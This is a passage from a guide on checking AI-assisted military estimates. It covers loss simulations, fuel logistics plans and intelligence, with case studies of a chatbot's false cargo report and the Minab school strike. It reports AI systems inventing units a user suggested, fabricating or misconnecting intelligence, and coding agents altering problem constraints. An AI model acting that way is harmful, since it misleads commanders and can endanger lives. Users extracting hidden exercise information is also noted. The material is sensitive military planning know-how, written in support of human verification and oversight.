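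The lower end of the range needs particular attention for weapons with no combat record. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) cites a book by Hughes as showing that people consistently overestimate weapons before using them in war. This applies to both sides' weapons, so friendly losses could be lower than estimated if enemy missiles are less accurate, or higher if friendly interceptors are less effective.

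Running a simulation thousands of times does not replace this check. The earlier convoy plan assumed a 70 percent hit rate against 20 missiles, when the true rate was 50 percent. A Monte Carlo simulation with 10,000 runs at 70 percent would give an average of about six missiles getting through, with a margin of error of a few hundredths. The true average is ten, and ten or more get through in only about one simulated run in 20.

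More runs reduce the error that comes from chance, but not the error in the 70 percent figure. The standard deviation doesn't help either, because it describes how the results vary if 70 percent is right. Three hand calculations are much more useful to the commander, because they show that the answer is ten missiles at 50 percent, eight at 60 percent and six at 70 percent.

With a language model, it is also worth checking that the runs took place. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models to generate random numbers from 15 standard distributions without outside tools. When a model wrote 1,000 numbers in one answer, the typical model passed the statistical test for only one of the 15. When the researchers requested each number separately, ten of the 11 passed none.

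Using code to generate the random numbers largely solves this. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that powerful models can produce reasonably good random numbers with tools, but it warns about seeds, the values that determine where a random sequence starts. Programs often fix the seed so that others can repeat the result. If an agent writes and runs a new program for each iteration but always uses the same seed, it repeats the same iteration hundreds of times. The log should therefore also show how the program set the seed.

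Some tools use a language model to take questions and a separate simulation to calculate the answers. GenWar Sim, from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, lets users ask a language model questions in ordinary language, but builds on an established military simulation framework. Results arrive in about a minute, according to the defence association AFCEA. This design makes it much easier to confirm that a simulation ran, but the reviewer still has the same questions about the parameters.

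Repeating a run with identical inputs shows how much an estimate depends on random variation in the model's output. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, had AI judges decide whether 378 player actions in a recorded exercise succeeded, and kept every dice roll the same. A second run changed 3 to 6 percent of the outcomes when a rulebook set the difficulty of each action and the AI could adjust it, and 14 to 16 percent when the AI set the difficulty itself. The exercise concerned a cybersecurity incident, not combat, so the percentages may not apply to loss estimates.

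Epstein also found that totals can hide changes in individual outcomes. A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes but changed the number of successes by only eight. By analogy, two runs that each predict three lost ships may differ on which three, and that matters if one of those ships carries the fuel. A tool can also be consistent without being accurate, for example if it reads the wrong row of a table every time.

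### Compare with another model and with past battles

An independent model has to use different data or a different method, so a second chatbot with the same missile tables does not count. Hughes describes how Jeffrey Cares, a naval officer, ran 275 battles in a Navy wargame simulation and compared the results with the salvo model's predictions. Some of the largest differences arose because ships in the simulation fired at targets that others had already chosen. The comparison exposed the salvo model's assumption of perfect coordination, though it could not show which model was closer to a real battle.

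Armed forces have a formal procedure for deciding whether to trust a model. In its instruction on modelling and simulation, DoD (2024), the US Department of Defense, distinguishes three steps:

- *Verification* establishes that the model matches its developers' description and specifications.
- *Validation* establishes how accurately the model and its data represent the real world for a specific use.
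- *Accreditation* is the official certification that the model is acceptable for a specific purpose.

A program that calculates three lost ships from 30 missiles in the example above would pass verification. Validation would require evidence that six real ships can stop about 24 missiles. Accreditation for comparing ship designs, Hughes's intended use, would not cover a forecast of next week's losses. The instruction also makes the Defense Intelligence Agency the final authority on how models represent foreign forces, and it requires records of the model's version and the sources and dates of its data. An officer reviewing an estimate can ask to see these records.

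*The Base of Sand Problem* (Davis and Blumenthal, 1991) found that the Pentagon's combat models were seldom verified or evaluated well, and that detailed ones often predicted attrition far above anything in the historical record. Both men had long worked in the field they criticised. Lawrence, who works for the Dupuy Institute, which sells a competing model, wrote in 2010 that most of the Pentagon's combat models had never been validated.

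Dupuy's models have been tested more than most. In one test against 66 engagements, his model predicted the winner about 85 percent of the time, and its casualty figures were off by 40 percent or less. These results are respectable, but 35 of the engagements came from the set his team had already used to develop and test the model.

Good overall results can also hide large errors in individual battles. *Validating A Combat Model (Part VIII)* (Lawrence, 1997) describes the battle of Tu-Vu, where 7,000 Viet Minh troops attacked 420 Moroccan defenders. A later version of the model predicted 140 defender casualties and 208 attacker casualties, but the actual figures were 250 and 1,200. The model also predicted the wrong winner.

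The 1991 Gulf War provided a rarer test, because the forecasts were made before the fighting. Anderson (2020), in *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm*, reports that the US Third Army expected up to 20,000 American casualties in the first five days. Dupuy's group forecast 3,337 in all. The actual number was 519, so Dupuy's forecast was much better than the Army's but still more than six times too high. Anderson argues that the Army's overestimate was harmful too, because it led the Army to prioritize medical support over combat power.

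Reproducing a battle is much easier than predicting one. Hughes summarises work by Thomas Beall, who tested simple models on 14 naval battles from the two world wars. The models reproduced the battles fairly well once Beall entered what had happened, including which ships fought, when they opened fire, what they aimed at and how often they hit. Hughes concludes that without that information, even the most detailed model has no predictive power. He prefers the term "corroboration" to "validation" because the evidence for a model is never complete.

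Losses in land combat are even harder to estimate. Many models use the Lanchester equations, which calculate each side's losses from the numbers engaged and their firepower (Lucas and Turkes, *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, 2004). But *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) found that neither of the two standard versions fitted the campaign. This may be partly because defenders use terrain and because fire can pin troops down without killing them.

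Past battles are most useful for spotting an estimate that is far out of line. If a tool predicts heavier losses than any comparable force has suffered, the estimate may be right, but someone should be able to explain why. The historical figures also need checking. Gallitelli recounts that American units in Vietnam exaggerated enemy casualties and understated their own to please their superiors.

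### Bias towards one's own side

The staff college's early agents favoured one side, and comparisons with history will not reliably show whether a tool does the same. The bias may come from a one-sided prompt. An article in War on the Rocks warns that AI players may also carry biases from their design or training data. Even if the model is neutral, the missile tables may overstate how well friendly weapons perform.

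A simple test is to swap the "friendly" and "enemy" labels while keeping all the forces, positions and weapons the same. The salvo equation gives each force the same losses under either label. If a language model's estimate of a fleet's losses is a quarter of its ships when the fleet is labelled friendly and nearly half when it is labelled enemy, the label is affecting the result. Answers vary between runs, so each version needs several runs. The test will not detect optimistic weapon tables, because the optimistic numbers stay with the weapons when the labels change.

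Institutions can also be biased in both directions at once. Davis and Blumenthal write that major Cold War exercises limited Soviet units to attack speeds that Western officers found believable, even though Soviet plans were more ambitious. They also argue that NATO exaggerated how quickly Soviet reserves could join an assault.

Adding a fixed percentage to the enemy's strength is a poor way to correct for optimism, because the threshold makes its effect depend heavily on the size of the salvo. Adding 20 percent more missiles turns a salvo of 25 into one of 30 and raises the loss in the example from half a ship to three, but it turns a salvo of 15 into one of 18 and leaves the loss unchanged. The adjustment also doesn't identify what the tool got wrong in either engagement.

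### Estimates of civilian harm

An estimate of civilian harm is a lethality estimate for people who are not the intended targets, and it can go wrong in the same ways. It depends on how many people are present and on each person's chance of being killed or injured. Suppose a tool lists a warehouse as empty at night, perhaps because its record of the building's use is out of date. The tool will predict no harm even if it simulates 10,000 strikes, because zero people multiplied by any probability is zero. If 40 people are actually sheltering there and each has a 30 percent chance of death or injury, the expected number of casualties is 12.

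Independence matters here too, because people in the same building face the same danger. A site where one person is always present and a site with a 2 percent chance of holding 50 people both have an average of one person at risk, so a commander who sees only the average cannot tell them apart. The reviewer should also ask for the worst plausible case. For each estimate of zero, the reviewer should find out whether someone looked and found no one or there was no information.

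When a staff underestimates its own losses, the error soon becomes obvious because its own force suffers. An underestimate of civilian harm may go unnoticed, since the civilians who suffer have no part in the review and the attacker may never count them. Missing counts also weaken the comparison with past cases. If nobody investigated earlier strikes, the records will show little harm, and a model built on those records will predict little harm next time.

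The location may influence a language model's estimate. Drinkall cites research that found biases in how such models treat territorial borders, geopolitics and the values of religious and linguistic groups. A reviewer can also use the name swap to check for this. If the reviewer changes the city's name but keeps the buildings, population and weapon the same, the estimate should not change.

A correction to one assumption has to be applied to every estimate that depends on it. For example, if an officer decides that a weapon is more destructive than the tool assumed, the estimated chance of destroying the target will rise. The estimate of civilian harm should rise too, but it may not if the tool calculates the two separately.

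### Correct the input and record the reason

Nobody compared the staff college officers' corrections with a known answer, so it is unclear whether they improved the agent's loss estimates. A correction is most likely to help when the officer has information the agent lacks.

Correcting an input is usually better than correcting a result. Suppose an officer thinks an estimated loss of half a ship is too low and changes it to three. The officer may believe that each enemy ship will fire six missiles instead of five, or that each friendly ship will stop only a little over three missiles instead of four. Either belief leads to a loss of three ships, but the first might justify bringing more ships, while the second might justify more training or a check of the radars. If the officer changes only the result, the old assumption also stays in place for the next engagement.

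An officer who corrects an estimate only because it looks wrong is more likely to introduce their own bias. The feeling that something is wrong is a good reason to investigate, since an experienced officer may have noticed something the model leaves out, but it is weak evidence for any particular replacement figure. In The Dupuy Institute's *Military History and Validation of Combat Models* (2017), Dupuy insists that validation has nothing to do with satisfying one person's military judgement. Davis and Blumenthal saw organisations accept models partly because the results agreed with the impressions of the most senior relevant officer. Third Army's planners were professionals, yet their highest forecast was almost 40 times the actual casualties.

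Questioning only unwelcome results, or only optimistic ones, is a sign of bias. A reviewer who calls the intelligence section about an estimated loss of half a ship should also call about a surprising estimate of five ships lost.

Limiting how far officers can adjust an estimate may help. In Epstein's experiment, AI judges ruled more consistently when they started from a difficulty set by a rulebook, could change it only within bounds and had to give a reason. Even then, one AI kept the rulebook's difficulty in 93 percent of its rulings and another in only 16 percent. Both were more consistent than when they could set the difficulty freely, but Epstein did not measure whether they were more accurate, and officers may not respond to limits as AI judges do.

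The record of a correction can be short, such as "Enemy salvo changed from five missiles per ship to six. Source: 0400 intelligence summary. Expected loss rises from half a ship to three." If the estimate comes from a simulation, the reviewer should run both versions with the same random draws, as Epstein did with the dice, so that luck does not account for the difference. The staff should keep both the original and corrected estimates so it can compare them with what happened in the battle or exercise. Over many comparisons, it can find out whether its officers' corrections improve the estimates.

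## How to check a logistics plan

A logistics plan can be well written and correct in nearly every line but still impossible to carry out, because all its lines depend on the same trucks, roads, storage tanks and hours. A language model can write "a second convoy delivers 500,000 litres on day 7" even if no second convoy is available.

*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared how often AI-written plans met individual requirements with how often they were right throughout. It gave language-model agents 120 travel-planning tasks, each in Chinese and English, with search tools and a database of several thousand records per task. The best model, GPT-5.2, averaged 88.5 percent on eight measures of feasibility, such as opening hours and correct costs, but only 35 percent of its itineraries were right throughout. Another model converted the itineraries into a fixed format before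 software scored them, so some failures may be conversion errors. Still, such a gap is unsurprising, because small error rates add up across a plan. If a plan has 20 independent requirements and meets each one 95 percent of the time, it meets all 20 only 36 percent of the time.

Suppose a model drafts a fuel plan for an armoured unit. The unit starts with 600,000 litres and burns 200,000 a day for eight days. Two convoys deliver 500,000 litres each, one at the end of day 4 and the other at the end of day 7. Supply and demand both come to 1.6 million litres, so a reviewer who checks only the totals will approve the plan.

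### Does each unit, depot and vehicle exist?

The reviewer should first check that everything in the plan exists, because a convoy's timing doesn't matter if it has no trucks. A logistics hallucination is a plan that relies on supplies, transport, movements or orders that do not exist. The plan might count fuel that no depot holds, assign tankers that no unit owns, include a convoy that nobody has scheduled or cite an order that no headquarters issued.

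A reviewer can check a logistics plan by matching every name and quantity against a record that the model did not write, such as the list of assigned units or the transport company's vehicle register. *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of an assistant that advised people guarding a simulated site. The assistant's instructions listed one armed unit, but when a user asked whether more could respond to a threat, it replied, "Yes, we do have additional Armed Units available." A reviewer who checked only that the site had an armed unit, and not how many, would have missed the error.

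The wording of the question probably contributed, since language models tend to agree with what a user suggests. Asking "How many tankers does the company have, and which record shows it?" is safer than asking "Can the company send another 25 tankers?"

If the second convoy's trucks turn out not to exist, the plan supplies only 1.1 million of the 1.6 million litres of fuel required. Changing the timetable will not make up the 500,000-litre shortfall.

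### Did anyone order each move?

Even if a truck and its load both exist, the truck needs an order to move. Officers in the staff college's wargame had to enforce a rule that no depot moved without an order. It is easy to write as if a move has been ordered when it hasn't, because "the depot moves forward on day 3" can describe a proposal, an order or something that has already happened.

A draft plan will contain moves that nobody has ordered yet, so the reviewer should separate proposed moves from those presented as already arranged. Each move presented as arranged should have an order number, an issuing headquarters and an acknowledgement from the unit that will carry it out. Each proposed move needs someone with the authority to order it, and enough time for the order to reach the drivers.

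Telling the model to follow a rule is less reliable than enforcing the rule in software. Price and colleagues found that users could get their assistant to reveal future events in the exercise. They changed its instructions to forbid this, but whether the change worked seemed to depend on the model. A program that rejects any move without an order number works the same way with any model, although it will accept a false number unless it also looks the number up.

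### Does the stock balance day by day?

The fuel plan has two shortages that its totals do not show. This table tracks the fuel through each day, in thousands of litres. It assumes that the unit stops when it runs out of fuel and does not make up the lost activity later.

| Day | Fuel at start | Burned | Shortage | Delivered at end | Fuel at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
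| 2 | 400 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 500 | 500 |
| 5 | 500 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| 6 | 300 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| 8 | 500 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 300 |

The unit has no fuel on day 4 and only half of what it needs on day 7. It finishes with 300,000 litres in its tanks, equal to its total shortfall on those two days.

The rule behind the table is short enough to put in a spreadsheet:

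Fₜ₊₁ = Fₜ − Bₜ + Rₜ

Fₜ is the fuel at the start of day t, Bₜ is the fuel burned that day and Rₜ is the fuel received at the end of it. The plan works only if Fₜ is at least 200,000 litres every day.

The table also shows whether a correction works. An officer who notices the empty day might bring the first convoy forward to the end of day 3. The unit then has fuel on days 4 and 5, but only half of what it needs on day 6 and none on day 7, so the total shortage is still 300,000 litres. To remove the shortage, the first convoy has to arrive by the end of day 3 and the second by the end of day 5.

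The 300,000-litre shortage does not depend on a hallucination, because every truck and litre in the table could be real. If the tool also invented the second convoy, the original plan leaves the unit with nothing on day 8, and the shortage grows to 500,000 litres.

### Do capacity, distance and time allow it?

Suppose each tanker carries 20,000 litres, so a convoy needs 25 of them. The road is 300 kilometres long and the convoy averages 40 kilometres an hour, which makes the drive seven and a half hours. The unit can unload two tankers at a time, and each takes 40 minutes. Unloading 25 tankers therefore takes 13 rounds, or eight hours and 40 minutes, which is longer than the drive. To finish by midnight on day 3, the convoy has to arrive by 15:20 and leave by 07:50. If the commander allows movement only at night, it has to leave the evening before.

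The same 25 tankers may be able to make both deliveries. They finish unloading at midnight and get back to the supply depot at 07:30 on day 4. If reloading takes two and a half hours, they are ready at 10:00, almost 22 hours before they have to leave again. That gives the drivers time to sleep and the mechanics time to work on the trucks.

An otherwise sensible correction may not work if the unit can't store the fuel. Sending both convoys on day 3 would prevent the later shortage, but it would bring a million litres to a unit whose tanks hold, say, 600,000. The trucks also use fuel. At half a litre per kilometre each, 25 tankers burn 7,500 litres on a 600-kilometre round trip, which is only 1.5 percent of the load, but the share rises with distance.

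A reviewer who changes a delivery time to fix the stock balance has to repeat these checks, because at the new time the truck may still be on the road or the pump may already be in use.

### What happens if one delivery fails?

The corrected plan leaves the unit with no fuel at the end of day 3, just as the first convoy finishes unloading. If that convoy is a day late, the unit cannot move on day 4. If it never arrives but the second convoy does, the unit has no fuel on days 4 and 5 and only half of what it needs on day 8.

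But the plan uses the same tankers for both trips. If the enemy destroys them on the first, both deliveries are lost and the unit has only its original 600,000 litres, enough for three of the eight days. Reusing the tankers passed the time check, but it is the plan's most serious weakness. Like interceptors that share a radar, the two convoys can fail together, so reviewers should not multiply their chances of arriving as if they were independent.

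An extra 200,000 litres at the start would cover a one-day delay, but the tanks are already full, so the unit would need more storage. The unit could instead use 150,000 litres a day rather than 200,000 until the convoy arrives, so that the opening stock lasts four days. Only the commander can decide whether the unit can do its job on that much fuel.

Asking a language model about the failure can help find consequences the staff has overlooked. *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making* (Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis, 2026) compared chatbots with officers on ten disguised historical battles, with updates such as a logistics failure. It concluded that the models could support officers but were not ready to command. However, the study assessed written reasoning, and a model can correctly explain the loss of a convoy but still count its fuel in the next table,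 so the reviewer should remove the delivery and recalculate.

### Letting the model propose and software test

Once the figures are in a table, software can do most of this checking. A constraint checker can only test a finished plan, whereas a solver searches for a plan that meets the constraints or proves that none exists. In the fuel example, a solver set to find the latest workable arrival times would return the end of day 3 and the end of day 5. If the road did not open until day 4, the solver would find that no timetable works, and the staff would know they had to find more fuel or burn less.

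*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known way to combine these programs with a language model. In an LLM-Modulo system, the model proposes a plan and outside critics test it. One critic might check stock and another travel times. If the stock critic finds no fuel on day 4, it sends that result back and the model revises the plan. The system accepts only a plan that passes every test, but the model may never produce one. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024) applied the method to travel planning and stopped after ten rounds if the plan still failed a test. A military tool that reaches such a limit should clearly mark the last draft as failed, because it will read as smoothly as a plan that passed.

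Kambhampati and colleagues wanted outside critics because they believed language models could neither plan nor check plans. When GPT-4 criticised its own answers to a puzzle similar to map colouring, its results got worse, partly because it failed to recognise correct answers. Newer models plan far better, but it still makes sense to use a separate checker. It applies the same rule in the same way every time, costs almost nothing to run, and is unlikely to repeat the model's mistakes unless the model wrote the checker's rules.

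Some designs give the model even less control. In *Reliable LLM-Powered Decision Engines for Large-Scale Supply Chain Operations* (2026), the model reads messy information, such as reports of a congested port, and suggests priorities, constraints and changes to parameters. Software checks that the suggestions fall within set limits, and a solver makes all the final decisions. The model can still give the solver a wrong travel time, although it cannot invent a delivery in the finished timetable.

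### How well language models plan now

The case against planning with language models relied on results that are now outdated. In early 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues reported that only about 12 percent of GPT-4's plans for simple test problems ran without errors and reached the goal. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) used GPT-4 to draft attacks in a military version of the video game StarCraft II. The model produced plans within seconds, but their scores depended on bridges crossed and units lost or destroyed, so a plan could not lose points for running out of fuel.

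*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models on 360 new and much harder problems. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. GPT-3.5 solved none of the problems, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. The best classical planner, a program designed to search for sequences of actions, solved 234, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245.

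The results for logistics were weaker. Gemini solved 30 of the 45 transport problems, against 33 for the best classical planners. On another set, about managing resources for rovers, it solved 16 and the best classical planner solved 34. The test did not cover planning with quantities and durations, and a fuel plan needs both.

Tools make a large difference to some models. Pati, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MathConstraint*, gave 12 models 329 problems in which they had to find an arrangement that satisfied every constraint or report correctly that none existed. The models attempted the problems first without tools and then with Python and general-purpose solvers. These are some of the results:

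| Model | Correct without tools | Correct with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6% | 77.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7% | 72.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.5% | 41.3% |

The test included only problems that at least one leading model had failed, so these rates are probably lower than a staff would see on routine work. How the models failed matters more to a reviewer than the rates. Without tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 72 percent of the time about whether a solution existed, but it often could not produce a valid one. A model's answer that a supply plan is feasible is therefore much weaker evidence than a timetable that passes the checks.

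Pati and colleagues also found that cutting the number of times a model could use its tools from eight to four lowered its score by up to 37 percentage points. A headquarters with slow or rationed computing may get worse plans than the published scores suggest.

Performance also varies with the type of problem. In *SCHEDBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 met every constraint in 61.5 percent of its schedules. It succeeded on 98 of 100 job-shop problems, which assign work to machines, but on only 20 of 100 problems in one set where project tasks shared limited resources. A supply plan is closer to the second type, because convoys have to share a limited number of trucks and pumps.

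Models can also write their own planning software. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) reports that models with Python but no commercial solver designed near-optimal methods for standard problems, including inventory control. In *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (2026), coding agents built schedulers to compete with commercial ones, though a commercial solver did better on one set of transport problems. The agents sometimes changed the standard mathematical description of a problem when it did not lead to good solutions. This can produce a better schedule, but the new description may omit a constraint, so a military reviewer should test the result against the original ones.

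*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters, which a unit might run on its own computers. Larger models, and models that reasoned for longer, were better at judging whether a single action was possible and what it would change, but they improved much less at judging whether a goal was reachable at all. A model of this size may therefore check each leg of a convoy's route correctly but miss that the convoy cannot reach its destination.

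### Calculation, geography and memory in military tools

Military users met several of these problems in May 2025, when the US Army War College tested Donovan in a week-long classified wargame. The college's *Issue Papers* list describes the game as the first classified wargame about war plans at the level of a theatre army, which commands the Army's forces across a region. The college published the findings that August as *Centaur in Training*. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), one of whom co-wrote that paper, later summarised them in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*.

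Donovan showed the weaknesses in calculation, geography and memory that Wilcox and Metcalf also report. When asked for a movement time, it guessed from its data, and its weakness in geography made its movement tables even less reliable. Users had to manage its memory of earlier rounds. Wilcox and Pfaff give no error rates, so it is unclear how inaccurate the movement times were. In another game that July, a team accepted a Donovan plan that exceeded its resources.

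Newer models mostly calculate correctly, provided that the tool lets them run code and they do so. A reviewer can test this in a minute by asking how long a 300-kilometre drive takes at two speeds. The answer is seven and a half hours at 40 kilometres an hour and ten hours at 30. If the tool gets either figure wrong, or cannot show the calculation, nobody should use its movement tables.

The staff still needs a separate routing program with current road data to check geography. The transport problems that Gemini solved listed every road between every pair of cities, so they did not test whether it could read a map. Without such data, the assistant used by Price and colleagues placed the site's main entrance on the north side, where there was water. Larger context windows and saved files help with memory, but the staff should still keep its constraints in a separate list and check each new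 draft against it.

A headquarters does not automatically get these improvements. The programme that paid for Donovan's licences could not pay for changes to the tool, and Wilcox and Pfaff report that Donovan's performance therefore did not improve. They argue that the Army should specify what it needs a tool to do, such as calculate movement tables, before buying it.

Commercial tools have had mixed results in smaller-scale tactical planning too. In *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025) adapted Palantir's AIP platform to draft courses of action for a battalion. The adapted platform produced effective plans for some scenarios written by senior military professionals, but it also misinterpreted data, gave inconsistent answers and lacked good map graphics.

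The assistant that Price and colleagues tested gave mostly credible advice, but it did not help its users. When facing 14 threats, they investigated 84 percent of them without the assistant and 67 percent with it, and resolved about the same share either way. They spent about a fifth of their viewing time on the assistant. It also had no data on where units were, so it could not recommend the nearest one. The ten participants worked for CAE, the company that built the assistant, and had no military experience, so trained officers might have done better. But a logistics officer who has to read a long explanation while convoys are moving must also divide their attention.

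### What a checker cannot catch

A checker enforces only the rules it has been given. If it has no rule limiting the unit to unloading two tankers at a time, it will pass a plan that unloads all 25 at once. It will also pass a plan that uses allied tankers whose hoses do not fit the unit's pumps, unless a rule covers hose fittings. *TACIT* (2026) points out that a language model that turns a written description into a solver's constraints cannot readily include a requirement the description leaves out. People may notice the omission only when the solver starts making bad decisions.

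Models also miss constraints that are in the description. In *Opt-Verifier* (2026), missing constraints made up 37.3 percent of the errors on one benchmark and 20 percent on another. These errors are harder to find than faulty code because the program still runs and returns an answer.

A model can leave out a constraint and still give a correct answer if the constraint makes no difference to that particular problem. *Peering Inside the Black Box* (2025) gives an example in which a model left out constraints and its solution was almost perfect. A checker that omits the storage limit will correctly approve the corrected fuel plan, because the stock never exceeds 600,000 litres, but it will also approve the version that sends a million litres on day 3.

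A logistics officer can test the checker with plans that should fail. The officer lists the constraints in plain words and writes one bad plan for each, such as a convoy with 26 tankers when the company has 25. If the checker accepts any of these plans, a rule is missing or wrong. The test won't reveal a constraint that the officer also forgot, so it helps to ask the people who drive the trucks and run the pumps what the list is missing.

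Two programs' results can also match because both are based on the same misreading of the problem. *VeriSimpl* (2026) had a language model check a solver's results by reasoning through simpler versions of the problem. Some wrong descriptions of the problem passed because the model misread the original text the same way both times. In the fuel example, "delivery on day 4" could mean the morning or the evening. If the plan and the check both use morning arrivals for the two convoys, the calculation shows no empty day, and the only shortage is half a day's fuel on day 6.

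False inputs are even harder to catch, because a plan can be wrong even when the checker's logic is perfect. A solver can guarantee only that a plan is feasible for the figures it received, and limits on those figures will not catch one that is plausible but wrong. Suppose the vehicle register lists 25 tankers, but ten of them are in the workshop. The checker will approve a delivery of 500,000 litres, enough for two and a half days, but the 15 working tankers will bring only 300,000, enough for a day and a half.

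## How to check the facts behind a recommendation

A constraint checker doesn't verify the figures it receives, so staff have to check the facts separately. A language model may have invented a fact, or it may have correctly retrieved stale data that was once true but is now false. Searching for the source record will usually reveal an invented fact, but stale data will seem correct because the record exists.

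Both problems arose in the 2026 Iran war. A chatbot misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo, and US databases listed an Iranian school as a military building.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, an intelligence report circulated across the US military with the false claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode that September in a CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four anonymous sources.

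The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). The analyst asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and produced the false conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it up the chain of command.

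US forces prepared to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air, according to extracts in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, found the chatbot's mistake and called off the boarding. One source said the report "almost started a war".

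The analyst could have caught the error by comparing the chatbot's answer with the manifest. Whoever released the report and the officers who planned the boarding could have asked which document identified the cargo. The format probably discouraged them from asking. Schuler (2026) notes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the format apparently made the analysis look like a conventional intelligence product.

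CNN did not learn what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times. The published accounts do not explain why the officials took a second look. The next error may be more likely to be caught if a routine check prompted them than if one officer happened to be suspicious. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before and that the services had no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in targeting, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

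Press accounts describe the cargo as a hallucination, but the chatbot might instead have wrongly connected this ship to an intercept that mentioned weapons components on an unnamed ship. That error would be harder to detect, because both documents would be genuine and only the link between them would be false.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials who say the strike killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12. Other counts range from 157 to more than 175.

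Press investigations have pieced together how a school came to be on a target list:

- *2013 to 2016:* A wall went up between the building and the Revolutionary Guard naval base to which it had belonged. Satellite images show the change, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026).
- *2019:* A US intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in a digital tool. But the tool had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation.
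- *Later years:* Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.
- *Shortly before the war:* Officers added the site to a strike list. Senior commanders ignored warnings about outdated target data because they did not want to delay the lists, according to two CNN sources cited in Pearls and Irritations' *US strike on Iranian school came after ‘bypassed warnings’*.
- *28 February:* The missile hit at about 10:45 in the morning, around an hour after the bombing began, according to the provincial governor, whose account appears in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

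Many people had a chance to stop the school strike. The analyst noticed the problem in 2019, but the Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees the database, still labelled the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command reportedly used that label to produce coordinates without checking it against current imagery, according to Just Security. Reviewers normally look at targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*), but they would have had little reason to doubt the label unless they compared old and new images.

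The Decoder also describes an optional procedure, target vetting, that checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official said skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it.

Two of the press accounts seem to conflict. In one, the analyst's note never reached commanders, and in the other, commanders ignored warnings. Both could be true if the warnings were about old target data in general and the note was about this building.

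### What is disputed about the strike

Press reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The role of AI is the most disputed. Albergotti's sources, including former military officials, blame the people who compiled and checked the target lists. But Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

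Both accounts may be true. If the database listed the building as military, a tool that worked as designed could still have recommended it. Former officials similarly said in O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the systems largely did what their makers had programmed them to do, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

Claude's role inside Maven is also unclear. The Decoder, like Kane and Chaudhry, reports that Claude suggested targets, but Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents for the rest of the system. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than human analysts. This ability would help only if someone had given Claude the newer information and asked it to look for a conflict.

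The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that targeting platforms can flag old data and prompt users to seek newer imagery. If the system did use outdated data, the institute says, the failure was preventable and resulted partly from how people had configured the system.

The Pentagon's inquiry could settle some of this, but its findings were still unpublished in late October. As of July, more than 120 days after the strike, the administration had not directly accepted blame, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). People briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times (2026) in March that they did not yet know why officers had used outdated information or who had failed to verify it. It is also unclear whether Maven showed the record's age.

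### Four checks and the errors they catch

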